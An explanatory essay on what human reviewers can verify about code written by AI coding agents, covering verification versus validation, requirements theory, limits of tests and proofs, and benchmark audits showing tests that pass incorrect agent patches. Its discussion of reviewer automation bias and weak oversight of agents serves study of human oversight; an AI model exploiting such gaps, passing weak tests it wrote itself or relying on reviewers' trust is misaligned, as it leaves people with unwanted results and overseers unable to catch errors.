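# Human review of code written by AI agents: what a reviewer can and cannot verify about what the person wanted

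## What a human is asked to approve when an agent writes code

In human review of agent-written code, a person approves what a coding agent has done, or is about to do, before it takes effect. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and continues over many steps with little human input. The reviewer may be the person who asked for the work or a colleague seeing it for the first time. Either can ask whether the code does what its description requires, and whether the description captures what somebody wanted. Software engineers have treated these as separate questions for more than forty years. They need different evidence, so a reviewer can answer one without answering the other.

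### One task, three approvals

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a manager at a company that sells coffee by monthly subscription wants to stop holding personal data on customers who have left. The manager asks an agent to "write a nightly job that deletes accounts inactive for twelve months."

The agent searches the existing code and finds a table of accounts with a column for each customer's last login. It then writes a plan: select every account whose last login is more than 365 days old, delete the account and its stored addresses, schedule the job for two in the morning, and add tests. If the agent stops here for plan approval, the manager decides whether to accept the written plan before the work begins. The manager has only a few lines of prose to review and, with no code written yet, can't tell how well the agent will carry out the plan. The plan may not mention alternatives, such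 as using a column for the last payment. It wrongly equates "inactive" with "has not logged in". Subscribers whose coffee renews automatically have no reason to log in, so the job would delete the accounts of some of the company's steadiest customers. The manager can read the mistaken rule in the plan, but has to think of those subscribers unprompted to see that it is wrong.

While the agent works, it may show the manager a permission prompt, which is a request to allow one action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), before it runs. Suppose the command is `python purge_accounts.py`. Its effect depends on the script's contents at that moment and on which database the machine's settings point to. The command is harmless on a test copy but destroys records on the live database. The manager cannot tell from the command alone which will happen, and has to open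 the script and the settings to find out. The prompt also covers only whether this action is acceptable now, so the manager could answer every prompt in the session correctly and still end up with a job that deletes paying customers' accounts.

The last approval concerns the finished change. A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes. A pull request submits the diff, with a description, for review before anyone merges it into the main code. A reviewer might get eighty changed lines in four files, a summary from the agent, and a mark showing that the tests passed. The reviewer can now check details that could not be checked before, such as whether the date comparison runs the right way round and whether the addresses go along with the accounts. The diff leaves out the unchanged code around those lines, the customer data on which the job will run, and usually the conversation in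 which the manager explained the purpose.

The passing tests are also open to some doubt, because they rest on the same reading of "inactive" as the code. Every test depends on a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is correct, and here the agent supplied it. One test checks that an account with a last login 400 days ago is deleted, and the other checks that an account with a last login 300 days ago is kept. Both would still pass if the job deleted loyal subscribers every night.

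In real use, coding agents do a lot of work between human checks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The agent produced about 2,400 words of output per turn. When a classifier rated the person as an expert at the task, the agent took about twelve actions and produced 3,200 words per prompt, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

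Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). These shares depend on a model's reading of transcripts, and the study left out non-interactive use, where a person presumably steers less. Leaving execution to the agent can also leave it some decisions about what to do. In the coffee company's job, picking a database column looked like an execution detail, but the column determined what "inactive" meant.

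### Intent, specification and Boehm's two questions

Intent is what the person wanted to be true once the work was done, which may differ from the wording of the request. Here, the manager wanted the company to hold no data on former customers. A specification is any statement of required behaviour that code can be checked against, whether it is written as prose, tests, types (declarations of what kind of data each part of a program accepts) or formal logic. The request, the plan and the two tests are all specifications, each more exact than the last. Verification is checking that the code satisfies the specification, and validation is checking that the specification, and so the product, is what the person wanted. The agent's job would pass verification against its plan but fail validation.

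The usual short form of the distinction between verification and validation comes from Barry Boehm, an American software engineer who worked at the defence contractor TRW. In verification a developer asks "am I building the product right?", and in validation, "am I building the right product?" (attributed to Boehm, 1984, in the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*). As another way to remember the difference, the National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) traces "verification" to the Latin for truth and "validation" to the Latin for being worth something.

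The two questions rest on a broad view of what an engineer is responsible for. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, argued that engineers must help work out a suitable specification and make sure the result is useful to people, as well as turn the specification into a correct program. His example was an order-processing project whose programmers did exemplary work by the standards of the day, deriving each part of the program from the level above it, but spent too little effort deciding what belonged at the top level. The finished system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the manual procedure it replaced.

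Boehm also doubted that anyone could completely settle the requirements before programming began. He cited an IBM software organisation where a quarter of the average project's requirements changed during development. People partly discover what they want as the product takes shape, so a plan that matched their intent when they approved it may not match it a few days later.

Vague wording makes matters worse, and making requirements testable only partly solves the problem. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, warned of requirements that look definitive but allow conflicting interpretations, which people discover much later. He recommended checking whether each requirement is testable. "Real-time response to status queries" is not, but a limit of two seconds for one type of query and ten seconds for another is. Setting these limits removes the ambiguity, but it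 cannot show that two seconds is what the user needs. A testable requirement can still be wrong, as "no login for 365 days" is.

In the large TRW and IBM systems that Boehm had data on, errors in requirements and design outnumbered errors in coding. Those systems date from the 1970s, so their proportions are not a guide to errors in a language model's output. They show, however, that well-run projects can make most of their errors before anyone writes code, and someone reading the code is poorly placed to find those errors. What a reader can establish from the code depends on the relation between the program, its specification and the world outside the machine.

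### Review when the author was a person

Modern code review developed on the assumption that a human had written the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) traces the practice to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM introduced formal inspections. Participants had fixed roles, including moderator, designer, coder and tester. They received an overview, prepared individually, met to inspect the code, and followed up on the corrections. The process was slow, but Fagan reported that it could find most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%.

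Later research weakened the case for holding review meetings. One study that Kamalı and colleagues describe found that reviewers caught most defects while preparing alone, and another found no significant difference in detection between groups that met and groups that did not. Contributors to open-source projects such as Linux and Apache could not meet, so they posted changes to mailing lists, where volunteers quoted passages and suggested alternatives, and the author revised and resubmitted. GitHub, a site for hosting and sharing code, opened in 2008 and made the pull request the common form of this exchange.

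Each of these arrangements gave the reviewer someone to ask. The coder attended Fagan's meetings, and on a mailing list the coder answered by email. Reviewers needed to ask because coders often didn't write down what they meant. Kamalı and colleagues cite an analysis of 333,001 GitHub pull requests in which 34% of the descriptions were empty. They write that without the coder's reasons, reviewers struggle to tell intended behaviour from defects. Some send clarifying questions back and forth, while others give up and approve with "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

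An agent's pull request changes who can answer a reviewer's questions. Suppose a colleague of the coffee company's manager reviews the deletion job and wonders why it relies on logins. The manager knows what the company wanted but did not choose the column, and may not know that anyone had to choose. The agent chose it and will produce an explanation if asked, but that explanation is more model output based on the same one-sentence request, which never mentioned automatic renewals. A human programmer could often explain both the purpose and the choice in one conversation. With an agent, the reviewer has to compare what the manager wanted with what the agent chose, and has no reason to do so without first suspecting a mismatch.

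### How much code models write

The share of code written by AI has grown quickly, at least at the companies that build the models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. This is the company's own count of lines merged to production that its records attribute to Claude, and nobody outside can check it. Anthropic calls the count conservative because the records have gaps and the remainder includes automatically generated code that no human wrote either. Its leaders have given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

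People have doubted such figures before. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Press reports later quoted him as saying this was already true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it was not. That conclusion predates the May 2026 count and does not refute it, but it is a reminder that the figure depends heavily on which code is included.

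The volume of code may matter more to a reviewer than the share written by AI. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Line counts are still a fair first measure of how much there is to read. Anthropic names human code review as a new bottleneck in its own work, and it now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, the company found that such a reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. Because the test covered only bugs that had already caused failures in use, it leaves open whether an automated reviewer can detect a misunderstood request.

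Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less checking than it warrants, also matters more when each reviewer has more code to read. Kamalı and colleagues list it among the unsolved problems of AI-assisted review. A busy reviewer may stop reading too soon when the diff is tidy, the summary is confidently worded and the tests pass.

### Finding out whether approval works

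If neither the code nor its tests contain any trace of what the manager wanted, a reviewer with nothing else to go on cannot work it out, however carefully they read. Researchers study how often real tests and specifications leave such a gap by auditing them for wrong programs that pass and correct programs that fail.

Audits of that kind do not measure the reviewer. To do that, experimenters use seeded defects, which are faults they place in code or in a prompt to see whether reviewers find them. Because the experimenters know all the faults, they can calculate a miss rate, the share of faulty or dangerous items that a reviewer, human or machine, lets through. Ordinary working records rarely allow this because nobody knows what everyone overlooked. But an experiment lasts about an hour and uses unfamiliar code, while people at work approve things all day. Usage logs and pull request records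 are needed to see how people review at work, including how often they approve an agent's actions.

Logs can't confirm that people got what they wanted. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" when a model judged that the person had achieved the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit (a saved change to the code). The company could not observe what happened to the code afterwards or ask people whether they were given what they wanted. The coffee company's deletion job might well have counted as a success. Researchers can survey developers about what they look for before they approve code, but the answers depend on memory and honesty. Case reports describe how approvals stopped a single wrong action or let it through, in more detail than any dataset, but they don't show how common such actions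 are. To find out whether reviewers would do better if they could see what the person wanted, researchers need a trial that changes what reviewers see and compares the results.

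## What can and cannot be settled by reading the code

Whether code does what somebody wanted depends partly on facts that are not in the code. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a system is for and writing it down. "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, separates statements about the world, where those facts belong, from statements about the program. A reviewer can use this distinction to work out which mistakes a given check could find.

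### Assumptions, specification and requirement

Zave and Jackson call the thing to be built the machine, and the part of the real world that matters to the project the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, reproduces their definitions. A requirement (R) is a property of the environment that the customer wants the machine to bring about. A domain assumption (W, for "world") is a property that the environment has with or without the machine. A specification (S) is a desired property that a programmer can implement directly and that helps to achieve the requirement. The three should fit together like this:

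W, S ⊢ R

R must follow logically from W and S together. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) uses K instead of W for the domain assumptions, and *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses D. Separately, the program must satisfy S when it runs on its computer.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that nobody enters without paying and that anyone who has paid can enter. The software receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect a person entering. To turn these requirements into a rule for the lock, the developer needs facts about turnstiles, such as that every entry follows a push and that nobody can push a locked barrier. If visitors could force the lock, the software might follow its rule while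 people entered without paying.

Jackson and Zave leave the choice of requirements to the customer. The zoo in their example does not require coins and entries to alternate, because that would inconvenience a teacher bringing a group of children. A programmer who assumed strict alternation would have written a simpler rule but made entry harder for school groups.

Jackson describes a specification as giving the programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. A reviewer who checks the code against that specification doesn't need to know more about the environment either. This makes the check manageable, but the reviewer can complete it without noticing that the specification rests on a false belief about the world.

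### One request and three errors

Suppose a company runs a website with 10,000 accounts, and its owner asks a coding agent to "remove inactive users". The agent writes a specification, "delete every account with no login for more than 90 days", and then this code:

```
cutoff = today - timedelta(days=90)
for account in all_accounts():
    if account.last_login <= cutoff:
        delete(account)
```

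The agent interprets the requirement as removing unused accounts and keeping those in use. Its specification is the 90-day rule. That rule meets the requirement only under the domain assumption that an account is in use exactly when its last login was at most 90 days ago.

In this made-up database, 9,960 accounts belong to people. Of these people, 7,948 last logged in less than 90 days ago, 12 exactly 90 days ago, and 2,000 more than 90 days ago. The other 40 accounts are service accounts, which other programs use for work such as nightly backups. Service accounts connect with a key and never go through the login page, so their "last login" field still holds their creation date, which is more than a year ago.

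The code deletes 2,052 accounts. Twelve of those deletions come from a coding error: `<=` includes people who logged in exactly 90 days ago, and the specification calls for `<`. With that fixed, the job deletes 2,040 accounts and matches its specification. But the domain assumption is still false, because 40 of those accounts are the service accounts, and deleting them stops the backups.

If someone exempts the service accounts, the job still deletes 2,000 accounts, all belonging to people who have stopped visiting. Suppose the owner only wanted to stop sending those people the monthly newsletter. Then all 2,000 deletions are mistakes, and if a separate mailing service keeps its own copy of the addresses, the job doesn't remove anyone from the mailing list.

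| Error | Accounts wrongly deleted | What a reviewer needs to find it | Does the diff reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<=` in place of `<` | 12 | The code and the specification | Yes |
| Assuming that every account in use records logins | 40 | Knowledge of how service accounts connect, or a list of the accounts to be deleted | No |
| Deleting accounts when the owner wanted a shorter mailing list | 2,000 | The owner's purpose | It shows the deletion, but not that the owner didn't want it |

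The counts are invented, so they don't show that smaller errors are generally easier to see. In other programs, a wrong boundary can cause severe damage.

A domain assumption can also become false after review. *From Failure to Alignment* lists both assumptions that change over time and assumptions that nobody stated fully among the causes of failure. If the company had no service accounts when the reviewer approved the job, the assumption might have been true at the time. The job would start deleting service accounts about three months after somebody created the first one, even though nobody had changed its code.

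False assumptions of this kind have contributed to fatal accidents. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing but is dangerous in the air. The requirement is to enable it only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense a runway directly, so a standard solution uses sensors that pulse when the wheels turn, and assumes that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. In September 1993 a Lufthansa aircraft landed very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw, and its flight computer failed to detect the touchdown. The pilot could not engage reverse thrust, the aircraft overran the runway, and two people died. Easterbrook notes that this was a major factor among several. A reviewer checking the software against the wheel-pulse rule would have found it correct.

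### Which approval can find which error

Easterbrook divides verification into checking whether the program satisfies its specification and checking whether the specification satisfies the stated requirements, assuming the stated domain properties hold. He divides validation into checking whether the developers have found and understood all the relevant requirements and checking whether they have done the same for the domain properties. Each of the three approvals provides a different part of the evidence needed.

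When the owner approves a plan, no code exists yet, so nobody can find the wrong boundary. The misunderstanding about the mailing list is still easiest to catch in the plan, because the owner will see the word "delete" and is the only person who knows that no accounts should be deleted. But the owner may not know that service accounts exist, and would have to ask whoever runs the backups.

The owner would learn as little from a permission prompt for `python remove_inactive.py` as the coffee company's manager did from a similar one. A dry run, which lists the accounts the script would delete without deleting them, would print 2,052 names. If one of them were "nightly-backup", a reader might well stop before approving the deletion.

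A reviewer can find the wrong boundary by checking the diff against the specification. A reviewer who had only the owner's request, "remove inactive users", could not call `<=` a mistake, because the request includes no 90-day limit, let alone a rule for the ninetieth day itself. Even the plainest coding error in the example is an error only relative to a more exact statement than the owner made.

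Easterbrook says that comparing a program with its specification is entirely objective and could be automated if the specification is precise enough. The same goes for checking that S and W yield R, if somebody writes all three down precisely, though in practice people usually do this check by hand, if at all. He calls validation subjective by nature, because people can disagree about what is true of the world and what the real requirements are.

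"Subjective" seems too strong for some assumptions. Whether service accounts record logins, for example, is a factual question that one database query would settle. But no query can show that the reviewer has thought of every assumption that matters. Easterbrook illustrates this with a joke about mice that stow away in an aircraft's wheel compartments and exercise on the wheels during the flight. Engineers can assess that risk, but only after somebody has thought of it.

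### What a thousand passing tests establish

Tests check a program on finitely many inputs, as Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out, so passing them does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. Statistics can make this more precise. Suppose that a tester draws 1,000 accounts independently and at random from the database, runs the job's rule on each, and gets the right answer every time. If the rule fails on a fraction *p* of such accounts, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row is

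(1 − *p*)^1000

This chance drops to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), which is about 0.003. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such test runs. As a rule of thumb, *n* passes with no failures give a bound of roughly 3/*n*, so a bound of 0.01% requires about 30,000 passes.

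A failure rate below 0.3% may still be too high. The boundary error affects 12 accounts in 10,000, or 0.12%. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss all 12 is 0.9988^1000, or about 30%. A tester who tries an account with a login exactly 90 days ago will find the error with a single test. Random tests are good for estimating how often a program fails, but a person who suspects a particular fault can do much better by testing for it directly.

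The bound also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tested ones. If the company buys a competitor and imports 3,000 accounts with blank login dates, the thousand passes are no evidence of how the job will handle those accounts.

Testing is also limited by the oracle, the rule used to decide whether a result is correct. Service accounts make up 0.4% of the database, so a thousand draws will include about four of them, and the job marks each one for deletion. If the oracle is the 90-day rule, the tester records each of these failures as a pass, and a million more tests would only add more passes. About 200 of the thousand draws will be people the owner wanted to keep, and these count as passes too.

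### What a proof establishes

A proof can cover every possible input. For the deletion job, a programmer might try to prove that the program deletes exactly the accounts whose last login was more than 90 days ago, for any table of accounts and any date. With the original code, the proof would fail for accounts whose last login was exactly 90 days ago, revealing the error that a thousand random tests miss about 30% of the time. It would not reveal any problem with deleting the service accounts, because the specification requires their deletion.

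In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) illustrates the problem with an imagined program for splitting a number C into factors. The specification says that it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then gives it 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. It returns 1 and the number itself for every input, and the proof is still sound. The programmer then rules out 1 as an answer, but a program could still return −1 and −14.

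A proof of correctness shows that a program and a specification agree. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency" and thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to call it correctness. When the two disagree, the failed proof does not show which one is wrong, and in practice people often have to adjust both. Smith still thought proofs were useful, because attempting one forces people to state their assumptions and often reveals bugs.

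One can also prove that the requirement follows from the specification and the domain assumptions. For the deletion job, someone has to write down the premise that every account in use has logged in within the last 90 days. Writing it down could help a great deal if the person who runs the backups happens to read it, but the proof is valid whether or not the premise is true.

Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* adds two practical difficulties. A flawless formal specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Proven components also have to work with unproven ones, such as databases and caches. A proof about the four lines above would assume that `delete(account)` removes one account and nothing else. If the database also deletes the customer's invoices, the proof doesn't cover that deletion.

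### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. People sometimes cite this result, known as Rice's theorem, to argue that proving programs correct is impossible. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, so two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs, and fail to finish on the same inputs, either both have the property or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is undecidable if no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. "Computes the list of accounts that the 90-day rule selects" is a non-trivial semantic property, so no universal checker for it can exist.

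The reason comes from the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. For any program Q and any input to it, we can write a new program that first runs Q on that input, throws away the result, and then correctly computes the list of accounts to delete. The new program meets the specification if and only if Q finishes on that input. A universal checker for the specification would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

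A proof about a particular program is still possible. The deletion job goes through a finite list once and compares two dates for each entry, so a student could prove that the corrected version follows the 90-day rule. Automatic checkers work within the theorem's limits by accepting only certain kinds of program, by sometimes answering "don't know", or by raising false alarms rather than missing errors.

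The theorem also has little to do with intent. It concerns properties that someone has already stated exactly, and the website's owner had not stated exactly what "remove inactive users" meant. Even a checker that could decide every semantic property of every program would need someone to specify which property to check.

### The dispute over proving programs correct

The British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of program verification, held that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. If he was right, a perfect reader could predict what a program would do from its code alone. Critics disputed his claim for very different reasons.

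De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification was bound to fail in its main purpose, making people much more confident in software. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result. Hardly anyone would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. A programmer who receives the message "VERIFIED" knows that the program is formally correct, but doesn't know the limits within which it will work.

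The part of this argument about readers is weaker now, because computers can check every step of a formal proof, however dull it is. In 1985 Smith put the limit of verification at programs of several hundred lines, while *The Specification Spectrum* describes verified projects of tens of thousands of lines. But De Millo and colleagues also opened their paper with the logician J. Barkley Rosser asking how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness matched his vague intuitive feeling for it. Better proof checkers have not resolved this, because a proof can be checked only after someone has written the precise definition.

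The philosopher James Fetzer (2001) argued in *Program Verification*, a reprint of a 1988 article, that deduction can establish truths about abstract objects such as algorithms, but not about what a physical machine will do. A computer can overheat or have a faulty chip, so any claim about its behaviour needs evidence from experience.

In *Program and Code*, Hähnle replies to a well-known claim that verification is impossible by separating two things that people call a program. He uses "program" for a mathematical object with an exact meaning and "code" for the artefact that produces signals in a device. On this view, a proof settles something about the program, and the mistake is to take it as a guarantee about the device. This seems the right way to divide the question, and it preserves much of both Hoare's and Fetzer's positions. But it gives little help to the reviewer of the deletion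 job, which would go wrong even on a computer that never failed.

Smith's criticism applies more directly to the reviewer. He begins with 5 October 1960, when the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles on the way. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Officials judged the report a false alarm, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argues that a proof of correctness would probably not have exposed the danger, because designers write both a program and its specification from a simplified model of the world. If the model left out the moon, the program and the specification would have had the same flaw.

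Logic can relate the program to the model, but according to Smith nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world. He thought simulations had the same weakness, because people build them from the model too. Test data invented by a coding agent is a simulation in this sense, and if the agent has no information about service accounts, the data won't include any.

Some failures have more ordinary causes than a poor model. In *Limiting Program Verification*, a reply to Smith, Ladkin (1996) points to a compendium of computer failures. Some came from human imprecision or carelessness, and others were subtle enough that only experience revealed them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, is closer to Smith. In a column quoted on egdaylight's blog, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". But coding errors caught before release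 don't cause accidents, so her remark may partly reflect how well engineers already find those errors.

### Can anyone verify intent?

The strongest sceptical claim is that no one can verify intent by reading code, and a version of it is certainly true. Two owners could send the same three words to the same agent and get the same code back, even though one wanted old accounts deleted and the other wanted a shorter mailing list. Nothing in the code can show which owner has the wrong program.

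In practice, reviewers usually have information beyond the code. An owner who wanted a shorter mailing list might see `delete(account)` and realise that the agent had misunderstood, as might a colleague who had heard that the job was about the newsletter. Finding one unwanted effect is enough to reject a change. Establishing that a change has no unwanted effects is much harder, because the reviewer would have to consider everything it does in every possible situation and know what the owner would think of each result.

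Reading the code reveals little about why its author wrote it that way. A `<=` that deletes people's accounts a day early looks the same whether the author wrote it by mistake or on purpose.

It may also be unclear whose intent counts. Smith imagines a chain of requests that starts with a people who want peace. Their president takes this to mean a strong defence, the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on through designers and engineers to a technician, who has to write a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal. The program may do exactly what the technician intended. In an ordinary company the chain is shorter, but the owner of a website, the marketing manager and the person who runs the backups might still disagree about what "remove inactive users" should achieve.

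The sceptical claim also assumes that the person had a definite intent before seeing the result. Boehm doubted that people could settle everything they wanted in advance, and even a very small request can leave something unsettled. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Many people who typed the request would not have considered the difference, but could choose immediately if they saw both answers.

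Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is right, and proposes tools that present such choices to the user as concrete examples. The website's owner might have no view about a customer who has been away on parental leave for four months until her name appears on a list of accounts to be deleted. The owner then decides whether she counts as "inactive". A reviewer could not have checked the code against that decision before the owner made it.

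## How often tests and written specifications miss what was wanted

A test can fail code that does what the person wanted, or pass code that doesn't. Wrong passes are more dangerous for someone approving an agent's change. Wrong failures are easier to find, because researchers have reason to check a task's tests when a strong model keeps failing it. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks that developers use to compare models.

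### Tests that fail correct code

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its tasks from issues (reported problems) that people fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a proposed change) without seeing the tests. Some tests check the fix, and others check that unrelated features still work. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 tasks for faults, with three reviewing each task independently. It kept 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

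Faults remained even after that checking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 had faults in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

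In one problem, a user wanted pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, to show the data types that programmers had declared. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of the diagrams runs. In another problem, a developer fixed three faults in a mathematical function with a single pull request. The problem description covers only one of the faults, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

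The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with impossible tests are more common among those that models fail, so the figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the same objection and notes that an estimate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample. The audit does give a minimum, since 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. That is more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated earlier. The true share with overly strict tests may not be much higher, because o3 passed the other 362 problems consistently. But those problems could still have tests that are too easy to pass, which an audit of failures would not find.

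OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly faulty. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and the total was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. The 445 unflagged tasks did not get the deeper review, so the counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

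OpenAI attributes the problem to the source of the tasks. People wrote the original issues and pull requests for each other, often over long conversations, and wrote the tests to check one particular change. Such tests specify one developer's solution more exactly than the need it was meant to meet.

The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

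### Tests that pass wrong code

Earlier studies had found wrong patches among those that passed the tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an agent running GPT-4, in which 12.75% were incorrect yet passed the tests. It also cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which an average of 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong.

Stricter tests find more faulty patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified, partly by deliberately changing the code and writing tests to catch the changes. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the new ones. The researchers read 100 rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

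New tests can also be too strict. Before its main count, *SWE-ABS* inspected all 500 tasks and revised or removed added tests in 53 of them because those tests depended on particular behaviour of the original developer's patch. Some correct patches may still be among the 2,184. Because of this kind of risk, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends measuring how many valid solutions a stricter test suite keeps as well as how many bad ones it catches.

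*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links, needed a matching change. A patch that changes only `escape()` passes every test, because the developer's tests check the output of `escape()` and never run `urlize()`. A reviewer would also have trouble noticing the missing change, because the diff doesn't include `urlize()`.

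Security patches can fail in a similar way, by stopping an attacker from crashing a program but also changing what the program does for everyone else. *PatchBench* (2026) therefore checks the program's output on harmless inputs as well as whether the crash is gone. When the researchers dropped the output check and kept the others, the share of tasks counted as solved rose by 4.7 to 11.3 percentage points, depending on the agent. The rise was 9.4 points for one agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released in 2026.

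In most of these studies, developers who knew the project wrote the original tests. In everyday work an agent may write its own tests, as it did for the coffee company, so incorrect code could pass more often than it does on benchmarks, though none of these studies measured this.

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

Even a thorough test suite covers only part of what a project's maintainers want from a change. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with people's judgements of the same code.

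In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. Of those four, one did not implement the core function correctly, three had missing or substandard documentation, and all had inadequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission usable. Four submissions is a very small sample, and the people judging them did not maintain the projects.

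METR (2026) published a larger study in March with four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. They came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five models for 95 issues, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years before, and did not tell the maintainers which patches came from people.

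The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had originally been merged. METR therefore counted 68% as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models' scores from automated tests were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers. METR concluded that, even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

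Maintainers rejected patches because they did not properly solve the issue, broke other code, or were verbose or did not follow the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also rejected more of its passing patches for failing at the core task. The change with Claude Opus 4 was mainly that patches that would have failed the tests now passed them, but with poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the quality. METR's "roughly half" therefore includes both patches that did not work and patches that worked but were untidy. The person who reported the bug might have been happy with an untidy patch that the maintainer rejected.

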